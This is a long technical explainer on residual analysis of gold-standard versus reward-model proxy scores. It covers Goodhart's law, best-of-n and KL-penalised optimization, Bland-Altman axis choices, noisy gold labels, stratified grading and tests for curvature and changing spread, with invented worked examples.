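# Residual analysis of gold-standard minus proxy scores across the proxy's range

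## Gold scores, proxy scores and the gap between them

Developers of language models need grades for far more answers than people can read, so they grade most of them with an easier method, often a reward model, which is trained to score responses as a human judge would. This grade is the proxy score, P, and it stands in for the gold score, G, which people trust more but is harder to obtain. The gold score may come from careful human raters, a program that checks the answer, or a larger model. Residual analysis takes the items that have both scores, subtracts the proxy score from the gold score, and looks at how the difference changes as the proxy score rises.

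The top of the proxy's range matters most, because developers keep the answers with the highest proxy scores or train a model to write more answers like them. A simple correction is enough if the gap between the scores grows at a steady rate there, but if higher proxy scores stop predicting higher gold scores, optimizing for the proxy can make the answers worse. Residual plots are useful mainly because they might show which is the case before developers do that optimization.

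### Eight answers

Suppose that a human grader and a reward model both mark eight answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Proxy P | Gold G | Residual G − P | Prediction f(P) | Calibrated residual G − f(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
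| E | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
| F | 7 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| H | 9 | 5.0 | −4.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The residual is gold minus proxy, so a negative residual means the proxy score was too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defines a "preference residual" the other way round, as proxy minus gold, so readers have to flip its signs before comparing.

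A residual plot puts the proxy score on the horizontal axis and the residual on the vertical axis. Statisticians who compare two measuring methods often put the mean of the two scores on the horizontal axis instead. A flat band of points around zero means that the proxy is right on average at every score. A flat band below zero means that the proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere, which doesn't affect the ranking.

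A downward slope means that each extra point of proxy brings less than a full point of gold. How much less follows from the arithmetic: gold equals proxy plus residual, so average gold rises by 1 plus the slope of the residual. With a slope of −0.5, gold still gains half a point for each point of proxy. At −1 it stalls, and anything steeper means that gold is falling. When the plot bends downward, the slope gets steeper toward the right and may cross that line. Between answers G and H the residual drops by 2.5 while the proxy rises by 1, and the gold score duly falls by 1.5. (One answer could be an accident. Nobody should diagnose a bend from H alone.)

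The points can also spread out as the proxy score rises, staying close to the average at low scores and scattering far from it at high ones. With such errors, called heteroscedastic, the average gap may be small even where the gap for any single high-scoring answer is hard to predict. A few points far below all the others suggest heavy-tailed error, in which extreme mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution.

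The last two columns of the table use a correction based on the calibration curve, E[G | P = p], which is the average gold score among items with proxy score p. Analysts estimate this curve by fitting a function f to the data, here the straight line f(P) = 2 + 0.5P. The calibrated residual, G − f(P), is negative at both ends of the table and mostly positive in the middle. This arch appears when a straight line is fitted to a relation that curves downward. A more flexible f would follow the curve and remove the arch. The average shape of the relation would then appear in f, and the calibrated residuals would show only spread and tails.

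### Putting two scores on one scale

Real reward models rarely share a scale with their graders, as the reward model and grader in the table did. Many use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is a step in the log-odds of winning a comparison, which has no fixed conversion to points on a grader's scale. Subtracting such a score from a human rating therefore gives a number with little meaning.

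The arbitrary constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding an amount c(x) to every score for prompt x preserves all rankings within that prompt but changes comparisons across prompts. Most residual plots pool many prompts. An offset of c moves a prompt's points right by c and down by c, because the residual subtracts the proxy score P. Offsets alone can therefore produce a downward slope.

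Subtracting each prompt's average score removes arbitrary offsets between prompts, but it also removes real differences in the quality of the answers that different prompts draw. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 percent of answers with the highest reward model scores, first using raw scores and then after subtracting the mean score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. With raw scores, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 across six open reward models, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting the mean lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

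Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a worse case, inside a single prompt. Suppose that raters compare step-by-step answers only with one another, and direct answers only with one another. Adding a number M to the score of every step-by-step answer and subtracting M from every direct one then changes no comparison in the training data. A reward model that fitted the data perfectly would still do so, but its residuals would move by M, which can be arbitrarily large. An offset shared by all answers to the prompt would not change which one scores highest, whereas a large enough M determines whether the highest-scoring answer is step-by-step or direct.

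Gold and proxy scores can be put on a common scale in several ways. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard and recentered every reward model so that the starting model's answers scored zero on average. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, then rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities they implied matched the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out comparisons. Dividing both scores by their standard deviations is cruder and builds a slope into the residual plot. The best-fitting line for gold against proxy then has a slope equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives residuals a slope of −0.3 even if nothing else is wrong.

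One can also replace P with the fitted prediction f(P), which is on the gold scale by construction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a similar step, adding a calibration layer that converts reward scores into probabilities, for applications that require a measure of confidence. Shifting or stretching all the proxy scores together then makes no difference, because the fit adjusts for it, but f cannot correct for an offset that differs from prompt to prompt. Another option is to replace proxy scores with ranks and plot the average gold score in each tenth of the ranking. Ranks need no unit, but they hide the distance between scores. If answer H ranks one place above answer G, its rank is the same whether the reward model gave it 9 or 90, and that difference matters to an analyst looking for trouble at extreme scores.

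### How a proxy comes under pressure

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the eight answers in the table all came from one prompt, best-of-8 would keep H, which has a gold score of 5, and discard E and G, which both have gold scores of 6.5.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

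The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimized model gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers from the optimized model, and it is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n, the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and only 10 at n = 60,000. KL divergence is useful for comparing models optimized by the same method, but not for comparing across methods. Gao and colleagues found that both the improvement and the decline in gold score took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. They also noted that a model can move away from its starting point in ways that affect neither score.

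### Three different gaps

The phrase "gap between proxy and gold" can refer to any of three things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

The simplest case is the set of residuals in a fixed pool of answers. For the experiments in *Whether or Where?* (2026), the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two collections of mathematics problems, and four reward models scored the same answers. Each answer gives one point on the residual plot. The language model had not been trained against those reward models, so the plot shows the proxy's errors on one model's ordinary output.

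The pool's residual plot may not hold for optimized answers, because optimization may produce kinds of answers that the pool never contained. How well it holds depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n selects answers only by their proxy score, so for a given prompt and independent draws, a winner with a proxy score of 0.9 has the same expected gold score as any other answer with 0.9. Selection leaves the calibration curve unchanged and only makes high proxy scores more common.

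The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shares this property. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, so answers with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. Real training runs can fall well short of this ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and both earned much less reward than the theoretical optimum at the same KL divergence. A model trained this way may produce new kinds of answers that also score 0.9, and the old pool provides no evidence about their gold scores.

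Another plot shows the average gap against optimization strength, with n, KL divergence or training steps on the horizontal axis. Each point is an average over many prompts, and Gao and colleagues call the vertical distance between the proxy and gold curves the "proxy-gold gap". The plot shows where the gold score peaks, but not whether the damage comes from a small error on every answer or a huge error on a few, since both can give the same average.

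Averages also hide variation in the residual between individual answers. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner is the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it is a sentence about potholes, with 0.95 and 0.55. The residual falls from +0.25 to −1.23, then rises to −0.40. The gold model scored the pothole sentence above the correct answer.

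### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error. An answer with a very high proxy score probably has both a high gold score and a lucky error, so on average its gold score is lower than its proxy score. This happens even if the errors average zero over the whole pool, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is fairly benign. If gold scores and errors are independent and both normally distributed, the expected gold score rises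 by the same fraction of a point for each extra point of proxy score, and the residual plot slopes down in a straight line. The answer with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected gold score, so the only mistake would be to treat its proxy score as accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, describes this as apparently the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes". Here, that means replacing P by f(P).

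In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and gold no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy rests on a relation that was only approximately right. For example, a low-degree polynomial fits the available data because the higher-order terms are tiny there, but selection then moves to values where those terms are large. The residual would bend away gradually. The second is a change in regime, for which they write G = M + x when the proxy M is at most some threshold a, and G = M + y when M is above it. The residual G − M is then x up to the threshold and y beyond it, so the plot can jump. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues suggest that answer length could cause extremal Goodhart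 in reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and optimization then produces answers much longer than any in that data, at lengths where more words no longer help.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The invented table shows why this matters for a residual plot. A line fitted only to answers A to F predicts a gold score of about 8 for answer H, which got 5. A line fitted to all eight answers predicts 6.5, because H's low score lowers the line. Including H in the fit therefore shrinks the apparent failure at the top from about 3 points to 1.5.

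Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises test scores by altering them. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Regressional Goodhart produces a straight slope if the distributions are normal. A bend or a jump can indicate extremal Goodhart, but other kinds of noise can also bend the plot without any change of regime. When Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall as the proxy score increased, they inferred that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

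## Which score belongs on the horizontal axis

The residual G − P contains the proxy score, so errors in individual proxy scores tilt a plot against P downward, just as arbitrary offsets between prompts do. This happens even if the proxy is right on average for both good and bad answers. Putting the gold score on the horizontal axis avoids this tilt, but graders make errors too, and a gold score that is too high by chance moves its point right and up.

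Medical statisticians have argued over this choice since the 1980s because they face it whenever they compare a cheap measuring instrument with a trusted one. Some put the trusted measurement on the horizontal axis, some the cheap one, and some the mean of the two. The choice can change the sign of the slope.

### Three slopes from one set of scores

The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two plotted quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. If σG and σP are the standard deviations of the gold and proxy scores and ρ is their correlation, their covariance is ρσGσP.

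With P on the axis, the covariance of G − P with P is ρσGσP − σP², and dividing by σP² gives a slope of ρσG/σP − 1. With G on the axis, the covariance is σG² − ρσGσP, and dividing by σG² gives a slope of 1 − ρσP/σG. With the mean (G + P)/2 on the axis, the cross terms cancel, so the covariance is (σG² − σP²)/2, and the variance of the mean is (σG² + σP² + 2ρσGσP)/4. The slope is therefore 2(σG² − σP²)/(σG² + σP² + 2ρσGσP), and its sign depends only on which score has the larger variance.

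Suppose that the gold score G has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the proxy score is P = G + Z, where Z is independent noise with the same mean and variance. This proxy has no bias for or against good answers, since at any gold score the proxy scores average to that gold score. P has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with G, so the residual G − P has a slope of −0.5 against P, 0 against G and −0.4 against the mean of G and P.

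If both scores follow normal distributions, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are luck. Yet answers with a gold score of 3 have proxy scores that average exactly 3. Both are true because fairly good answers vastly outnumber excellent ones, so most answers that reach a proxy score of 3 are fairly good ones with a large lucky error. Statisticians call this effect regression toward the mean, and it is also known as regressional Goodhart.

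(A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again would not redraw Z. "Noise" here means anything about an answer that moves the proxy score and is unrelated to the gold score, perhaps a confident tone.)

### The case for the mean

Martin Bland and Douglas Altman made the mean of the two measurements the standard choice for the horizontal axis in medicine. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, but the two meters disagreed by up to 80 liters per minute. Plotting the differences on the vertical axis made this disagreement easy to see. Neither meter was certain to be correct, so the mean of the two readings was the best available estimate of the truth.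 They warned that plotting the difference against either reading alone would be a mistake because the difference "will be related to each". The paper became one of the most cited in any field and placed 29th on a ranking mentioned in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms* (Mansournia, Waters and colleagues, 2021).

Some researchers objected that a gold standard, where one exists, should be plotted alone on the horizontal axis. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, called this misguided and tested it on 200 pairs of systolic blood pressure readings, taken at the arm with the standard method and at the finger with the new one. Finger readings were 4.3 mm Hg higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 14.6 mm Hg. The variance was 542 for the arm and 658 for the finger, with a correlation of 0.83.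 In the table, the arm reading is the gold score and the finger reading is the proxy. Bland and Altman subtracted the standard from the test, so the signs of their correlations are reversed here. The blood pressure slopes are calculated from the variances and correlation above.

| Horizontal axis | Slope of G − P | Worked example | Blood pressure, slope | Blood pressure, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
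| Proxy P | ρσG/σP − 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Gold G | 1 − ρσP/σG | 0 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Mean of G and P | 2(σG² − σP²)/(σG² + σP² + 2ρσGσP) | −0.4 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

Bland and Altman wrote of the plots against the finger and arm readings, "Thus we get significant correlations in different directions!" Some correlation was inevitable. When the two methods have equal variances and correlate at ρ, the correlation between their difference and either method has magnitude √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0.29 for ρ = 0.83. The correlation with the arm reading was only about half that. Bland and Altman attributed the shortfall to a real tendency for finger readings to exceed arm readings by more at higher pressures.

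They defended the mean because the slope of the differences against it is zero when the two measurements have equal variances, and a real trend makes those variances unequal. An instrument that reads too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top increases the variance of its readings, which tilts the plot. A later simulation in Bland and Altman (2003), *Applying the Right Statistics*, gave 100 simulated people two equally noisy and unbiased measurements, X and Y. The difference Y − X had a correlation of −0.31 with X and +0.21 with Y, both statistically significant, but only −0.06 with their average.

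This defense holds only if the two methods are about equally noisy. Bland and Altman acknowledged that unequal noise can also make the variances differ, but expected the effect to be noticeable only if one method had considerably more error than the other. Assuming similar noise may be safe for two blood pressure monitors, but not for a reward model and a careful human grader, because people accept a proxy knowing it is less accurate. In the worked example, the gold score has no noise and the proxy has a lot, and the plot against the mean slopes at −0.4 even though the proxy treats good and bad answers equally.

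### The case for regression

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argued against putting the mean on the horizontal axis, using a simulated instrument that is correctly calibrated by construction. An imaginary manufacturer measures 400 people with the instrument and a trusted criterion, fits a line predicting the criterion from the raw readings, and builds this line into the instrument. A researcher then checks the instrument on another 400 people. Regressing the criterion on the instrument's readings gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, apart from sampling error, so the readings need no correction. But when the researcher plots criterion minus instrument against their mean, the points slope upward, as if the instrument read too low for people with high values.

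This happens because a least-squares prediction varies less than the score it predicts, and here σP = ρσG. Substituting this into the three slope formulas gives exactly 0 against P, 1 − ρ² against G, and a value in between against the mean. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, worked out the expected values for Hopkins's simulation. The criterion has a variance of 178, the calibrated instrument has a variance of about 134, and their correlation is 0.867. The slope of gold minus proxy against the mean is then 0.15, and by the same arithmetic it would be 0.25 against the criterion.

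Calibrated residuals behave the same way. In the worked example, the best prediction is f(P) = P/2, and G − f(P) is flat against P but has a slope of 0.5 against G. Answers with a gold score of 3 receive an average prediction of 1.5. The predictions are as accurate as they can be given P alone, which requires them to stay closer to the average than the gold scores do. An analyst who saw only the plot against G might wrongly conclude that the calibration had failed at high scores.

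Hopkins also considered two unbiased measures of a quantity with a standard deviation of 5, where the measures' errors had standard deviations of 1 and 2. He correctly noted that the difference between any two of the three (the two measures and the true value) slopes when plotted against their mean. But the formula gives slopes with magnitudes of only 0.02 to 0.08, so this example is weak evidence against Bland and Altman's claim that modest differences in noise are harmless.

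In the 2021 reply, Mansournia and colleagues, including Bland and Altman, objected that Hopkins had used the Bland-Altman method to validate a model, which it was not designed for, and that least-squares regression is incorrect when the predictor contains measurement error. The second objection depends on what the regression is for. Noise in P flattens the line, so its slope is a bad estimate of how gold scores relate to an error-free version of the proxy. But people who use the proxy will have scores with the same noise, and the flattened line is the right one for predicting gold scores from those. Bland and Altman had recommended regression in 2003 for predicting the old method's reading from the new one, especially when the two use different units.

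### The case for the reference method

Krouwer's 2008 letter to a statistics journal, *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2 ...*, argued for plotting the difference against the reference method alone. According to the manual for the statistics software Analyse-it, the reasoning is that a reference method is the best estimate of the true value. Mansournia and colleagues called this a sweeping generalization from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation.

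The rule requires a gold score with almost no noise, and when that condition holds, plotting against the mean can give badly wrong results. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two ...*, simulated a nearly exact reference with values from 25 to 50. The new method's readings were 7 plus 0.75 times the true value, plus noise, so they were about right at 25 and 5.5 too low at 50. Regressing the difference on the reference recovered this compression reasonably well, with an estimate of 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.67 to 0.91) for the true 0.75. The plot against the mean gave 0.99, which would mean almost no compression. The compression had reduced the variance of the new method's readings by about 23 units and the noise had added about 23, so the two methods had nearly equal variances and the slope against the mean was close to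 zero.

Taffé and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data from a smartphone app that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. The reference values came from a dietician who weighed the food to the gram. The differences were almost flat around zero when plotted against the mean, but plotting them against the dietician's figures showed that the app overestimated meals below about 200 kilocalories and underestimated larger ones.

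One example in Bland and Altman's 2003 paper looks weaker in this light. The original researchers had plotted the percentage error of ultrasound estimates of fetal weight against actual birthweight, and Bland and Altman dismissed the downward trend as the familiar artifact. But the error in weighing a newborn is surely small compared with the spread of weights in that sample, which had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, so noise on the horizontal axis could hardly have produced much of a slope. Bland and Altman also argue that no such trend appears in the plain scatter plot of the two weights, so the cause of the trend remains unclear.

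### Two questions with different answers

Most of the disagreement over the axis comes from using the plot for different purposes. An analyst who wants to know what gold score G to expect at a given proxy score P fixes P and averages over G. To find out whether the proxy scores good answers incorrectly, the analyst instead fixes the true quality of the answer and averages over P.

P belongs on the horizontal axis when the goal is to predict gold scores. The slope of the residuals against P is the regressional effect, which is a real shortfall in gold score even though noise in the proxy causes it. In the worked example, a developer whose best-of-n winner has a proxy score of 3 should expect a gold score of 1.5.

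The same slope is misleading as a test of whether the proxy is biased on good answers. Bland and Altman describe an example from body fat research. Prior and colleagues compared an X-ray scanner with a more elaborate method and found that the elaborate method's fat percentage was about 3.30 plus 0.85 times the scanner's. Tothill and colleagues concluded that the scanner's readings were too low for the leanest women and too high for the fattest. The line is fine for prediction, since a woman whom the scanner puts at 40 percent fat probably has about 37 percent by the elaborate method. But it can't show that the scanner is biased for fat women, because an unbiased scanner with some noise would produce the same kind of line. The women with the highest readings would include many whose readings happened to be too high.

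The slope against P also depends on the pool of answers. If the noise variance stays at 1 but the variance of the gold scores is 4 instead of 1, the slope becomes −0.2, and an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2.4. In a pool of very similar answers, with a gold variance of 0.25, the slope is −0.8 and the expected gold score is 0.6. The proxy's noise variance is the same in all three pools, and the residual's slope against a noise-free gold score is zero in each. Answers to a single prompt usually vary less in quality than answers to many prompts, so a steeper slope within one prompt is no evidence that the reward model is less accurate on that prompt.

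Bland and Altman showed that correlations have the same weakness. Their two simulated measurements correlated at 0.86 overall, but at 0.60 among people with true values of 10 or less and 0.62 among the rest.

### When the gold score is noisy

So far the grader in the worked example has been perfect. Now let T be the true quality of an answer, with a variance of 1, and suppose the grader's score is T plus independent noise. The proxy is still T plus noise with a variance of 1.

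| Variance of gold noise | Slope against P | Slope against G | Slope against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.33 | −0.18 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.67 | +0.29 |

Gold noise does not bias the slope against P, because errors that average zero at every proxy score cancel out of the average gold score. But a gold noise variance of 1 raises the variance around the line from 0.5 to 1.5, so an analyst needs three times as many graded answers to estimate the slope as precisely as without the noise.

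When the residuals are plotted against G instead, noise in the gold scores creates a spurious upward slope. The proxy seems to underrate the best answers, but some of those answers scored high only because their graders were generous. The plot against the mean is flat only when the two noise variances are equal, which is again Bland and Altman's assumption.

Taffé and colleagues suggest treating the reference as exact only if the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of the reference's errors. At that ratio, two independent gradings of the same answers would have a correlation of about 0.99, which is hard for human essay graders to reach. At a more ordinary correlation of 0.8, the ratio is only 4, and the residuals of an unbiased proxy would have a slope of +0.2 against G. A gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used easily meets the standard, because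 it gives an answer the same score every time and the experiment treats that score as the truth.

If better answers tend to get higher proxy scores, independent noise in the gold scores can only raise the slope against G, so it can't explain a negative slope. The eight invented answers from the previous section have a slope of −0.5 against P and −0.24 against G. In a larger sample, a negative slope against G would suggest that the proxy exaggerates real differences in quality.

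An upward slope is harder to interpret, and may be impossible to interpret with only one grading per answer. In Taffé and colleagues' simulation, both methods have a variance of about 52 and their covariance is about 39. Two unbiased measurements of a quantity with a variance of 39, each with a noise variance of 13, would have the same variances and covariance. If everything is normally distributed and one of these measurements is also off by a suitable constant, the two situations produce data with the same distribution. We therefore can't determine whether the proxy compresses the scale, as it does in the simulation, whichever score we put on the horizontal axis.

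A second grading of each answer can distinguish the compressed proxy from the unbiased one. Bland and Altman wanted each method to measure every subject at least twice, and Taffé and colleagues call for repeated measurements from at least one method when the simple assumptions fail. With two independent gradings, G₁ and G₂, the analyst can put G₁ on the horizontal axis and G₂ − P on the vertical axis. The error in G₁ then affects only the horizontal axis, so it can't create a slope by itself. If the proxy rises by β points for each point of true quality, the slope is (1 − β)r, where r is the correlation between the two gradings, and dividing by r gives 1 − β. On this plot, the compressed proxy would show a slope of 0.25 and the unbiased one a slope of 0.

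This assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated to the proxy's. If both overrate long answers, for instance, an answer that the proxy scores too high will probably get too high a gold score as well. If the gold and proxy noise each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the slope against P flattens from −0.5 to −0.25. An answer with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 2.25, but its expected true quality is still 1.5. Adding a second grader who also overrates long answers would not reveal this difference.

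## Estimating the mean, spread and tail of the gap

A residual plot needs gold scores at the top of the proxy's range, but random sampling provides very few. If graders mark 200 randomly chosen answers, only about 2 will be in the top 1 percent by proxy score. Yet even best-of-100 optimization against the proxy has a 63 percent chance of selecting an answer in the top 1 percent of those the model would give to that prompt.

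If the residuals in a band of proxy scores have a standard deviation of s and graders mark n answers there, the 95 percent margin of error for the band's mean residual is 1.96s/√n. With 2 answers, the margin is about 1.4s, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1s takes (1.96/0.1)², or about 384, gold labels in that band. An analyst who sampled at random would need about 38,400 gold labels to get 384 in the top 1 percent of proxy scores. If 1 percent of the answers in a band are disasters, graders must mark about 300 answers there for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

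### Choosing which answers to grade

Proxy scores are cheap, so the analyst can collect them for a large pool of answers and then decide which ones to send to the graders. In a pool of 40,000 answers, the top 1 percent contains 400. With a budget of 1,000 gold labels, the analyst could send all 400 and pick 60 at random from each tenth of the other 39,600. The margin of error would then be about 0.1 standard deviations in the top band and 0.25 in each of the others.

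Analysts should choose which answers to gold-score using only the proxy score. If they also pick answers that look suspicious, the sample will contain too many bad ones, and the average gold score at those proxy scores will come out too low.

Averages over the whole pool need weights, because each of the 600 lower-scoring answers in this example represents 66 answers and each top answer represents only itself. If the mean residual is −2 in the top 1 percent and zero elsewhere, the plain average of the 1,000 residuals is −0.8, but the pool's average is −0.02. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) corrects for uneven sampling by dividing each residual by the probability that its answer was chosen for grading.

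Bland and Altman consider samples with extra extreme values desirable for comparing methods over their full range, even though such samples raise the correlation between the two scores. The birthweights in the fetal weight study, for example, had nearly twice the standard deviation of an unselected group of British births.

### Fitting the mean

The easiest way to estimate the mean residual is to sort the answers by proxy score, split them into bins of equal size and average the residuals in each bin. The top bin needs to be divided more finely. If gold scores fall 2 points short of proxy scores only in the top 1 percent of answers, the mean residual for the top 10 percent drops by just 0.2.

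A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. It can bend in several places, and a penalty on its coefficients limits how closely it follows random noise. Splines use the data more efficiently than bins, but the curve can swing widely near the ends, where there are few answers.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. It should be fitted to the gold scores rather than the residuals, because the average residual often falls as the proxy score rises. The method goes through the answers in order of proxy score and merges neighboring groups whenever the later group has a lower average. In the invented table of eight answers, the gold scores of answers E to H are 6.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 5.0. Merging E with F gives an average of 6.0, and merging G with H gives 5.75. Because the second average is lower, the two groups also merge,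 and all four answers get the same prediction of 5.875.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) compared bins, splines and isotonic regression on human-rated summaries, translations and stories. In most tests, one rater's score was the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores was the gold score. In one test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy. They fitted each curve to 30 percent of the items, used it to predict how much the average gold score would rise if high-proxy items received more weight, and checked the predictions on the other 70 percent. Bins had the largest error in all four settings. For summaries with a human proxy, the average error was 0.030 rating points for bins, 0.013 for splines and 0.012 for isotonic regression.

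These tests used very weak optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 0.1, while even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19. They are good evidence against coarse bins, but they can't show which method works best in the top 1 percent.

Choi and colleagues chose the number of bins (from 3 to 12) and knots (from 4 to 8) by cross-validation, which fits the curve to four fifths of the data, measures its error on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. This method selects the curve with the lowest average error, which depends mostly on the middle of the range because most answers are there. An analyst who cares about the top of the range should therefore place some knots there.

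### Testing for a bend

The standard way to test for curvature is to fit G = a + bP + cP² and check whether c differs from zero. Subtracting P from both sides lowers b by 1 and leaves c unchanged, so the test gives the same result for residuals as for gold scores.

For the eight invented answers, c is −0.155 (95 percent interval −0.29 to −0.02), a statistically significant downward bend. Without answer H, the estimate is −0.095 (−0.30 to +0.11), so the evidence for the bend depends on one answer. Squaring gives distant points a lot of influence. An answer 8 standard deviations from the mean proxy score has a squared distance of 64, compared with an average of 1.

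Choi and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own curvature measure, which depends mainly on the covariance between the gold score and the squared distance of the proxy score from its mean. When they turned 1 percent of the proxy scores into outliers 8 standard deviations high, the new estimates for the story data correlated at −0.11 with the originals. With outliers in the gold scores instead, the correlations stayed above 0.95. Even without added outliers, typical samples of about 270 to 480 rated items gave 95 percent intervals for curvature that included zero in 25 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A second expert rating of each summary reduced the average error in the curvature estimate by about 30 percent.

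A negative c means only that gold scores rise more slowly as the proxy score increases, and they may level off without ever falling. To check whether they fall, the analyst can fit a separate line to the top band and test whether the slope of the gold score is below zero, which is equivalent to testing whether the residual slope is below −1.

### Measuring the spread

Analysts should measure the spread around a fitted curve. If they fit a straight line to a curved relation, the residuals will be large wherever the line misses the curve, and a test for a change in spread may give a false positive.

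The Breusch–Pagan test, published in 1979, squares the residuals from the fit and regresses them on the proxy score. Under the null hypothesis, the variance is the same everywhere, so the slope of this second regression should be close to zero (Gundersen, 2022, *Breusch–Pagan Test for Heteroscedasticity*). The common test statistic is nR², where n is the number of items and R² is the share of variation in the squared residuals that the second regression explains. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. With 400 items, an R² of 1 percent is enough, so a significant result can reflect a very small change in spread. The original test assumed normal errors, and Roger Koenker removed this assumption in 1981.

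If the points scatter widely at both ends of the range and narrowly in the middle, the squared residuals may have no overall slope, so the Breusch–Pagan test can miss the pattern. White's test, from 1980, adds squares and cross-products of the predictors to the second regression, which means adding just P² when the proxy is the only predictor. PanelBox's documentation page *White Test* describes the test as more general because it assumes no particular form for the variance. However, a regression on P and P² can still miss extra spread confined to the very top of the range.

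Squaring also removes the sign of each residual, so neither test shows whether the proxy is making worse mistakes in both directions or only overrating more answers. Quantile regression can separate these cases because it estimates the value that a chosen share of residuals fall below at each proxy score, rather than the average residual. For the 5 percent line, the fitting procedure penalizes a point below the line 19 times as heavily as a point the same distance above it, which pushes the line down until only about 5 percent of points are below it. If the 5 percent line falls at high proxy scores while the 95 percent line stays flat, the proxy is badly overrating more answers there.

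| Change as the proxy score rises | Breusch–Pagan | White | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread grows steadily | Detects it | Detects it | Lines move apart |
| Spread is wide at both ends | Can miss it | Detects it | Needs curved lines |
| Only the overrated answers get worse | Detects spread, not direction | Detects spread, not direction | Lower line falls |
| Errors become rarer but far larger, with equal variance | Misses it | Misses it | Needs a very low line |

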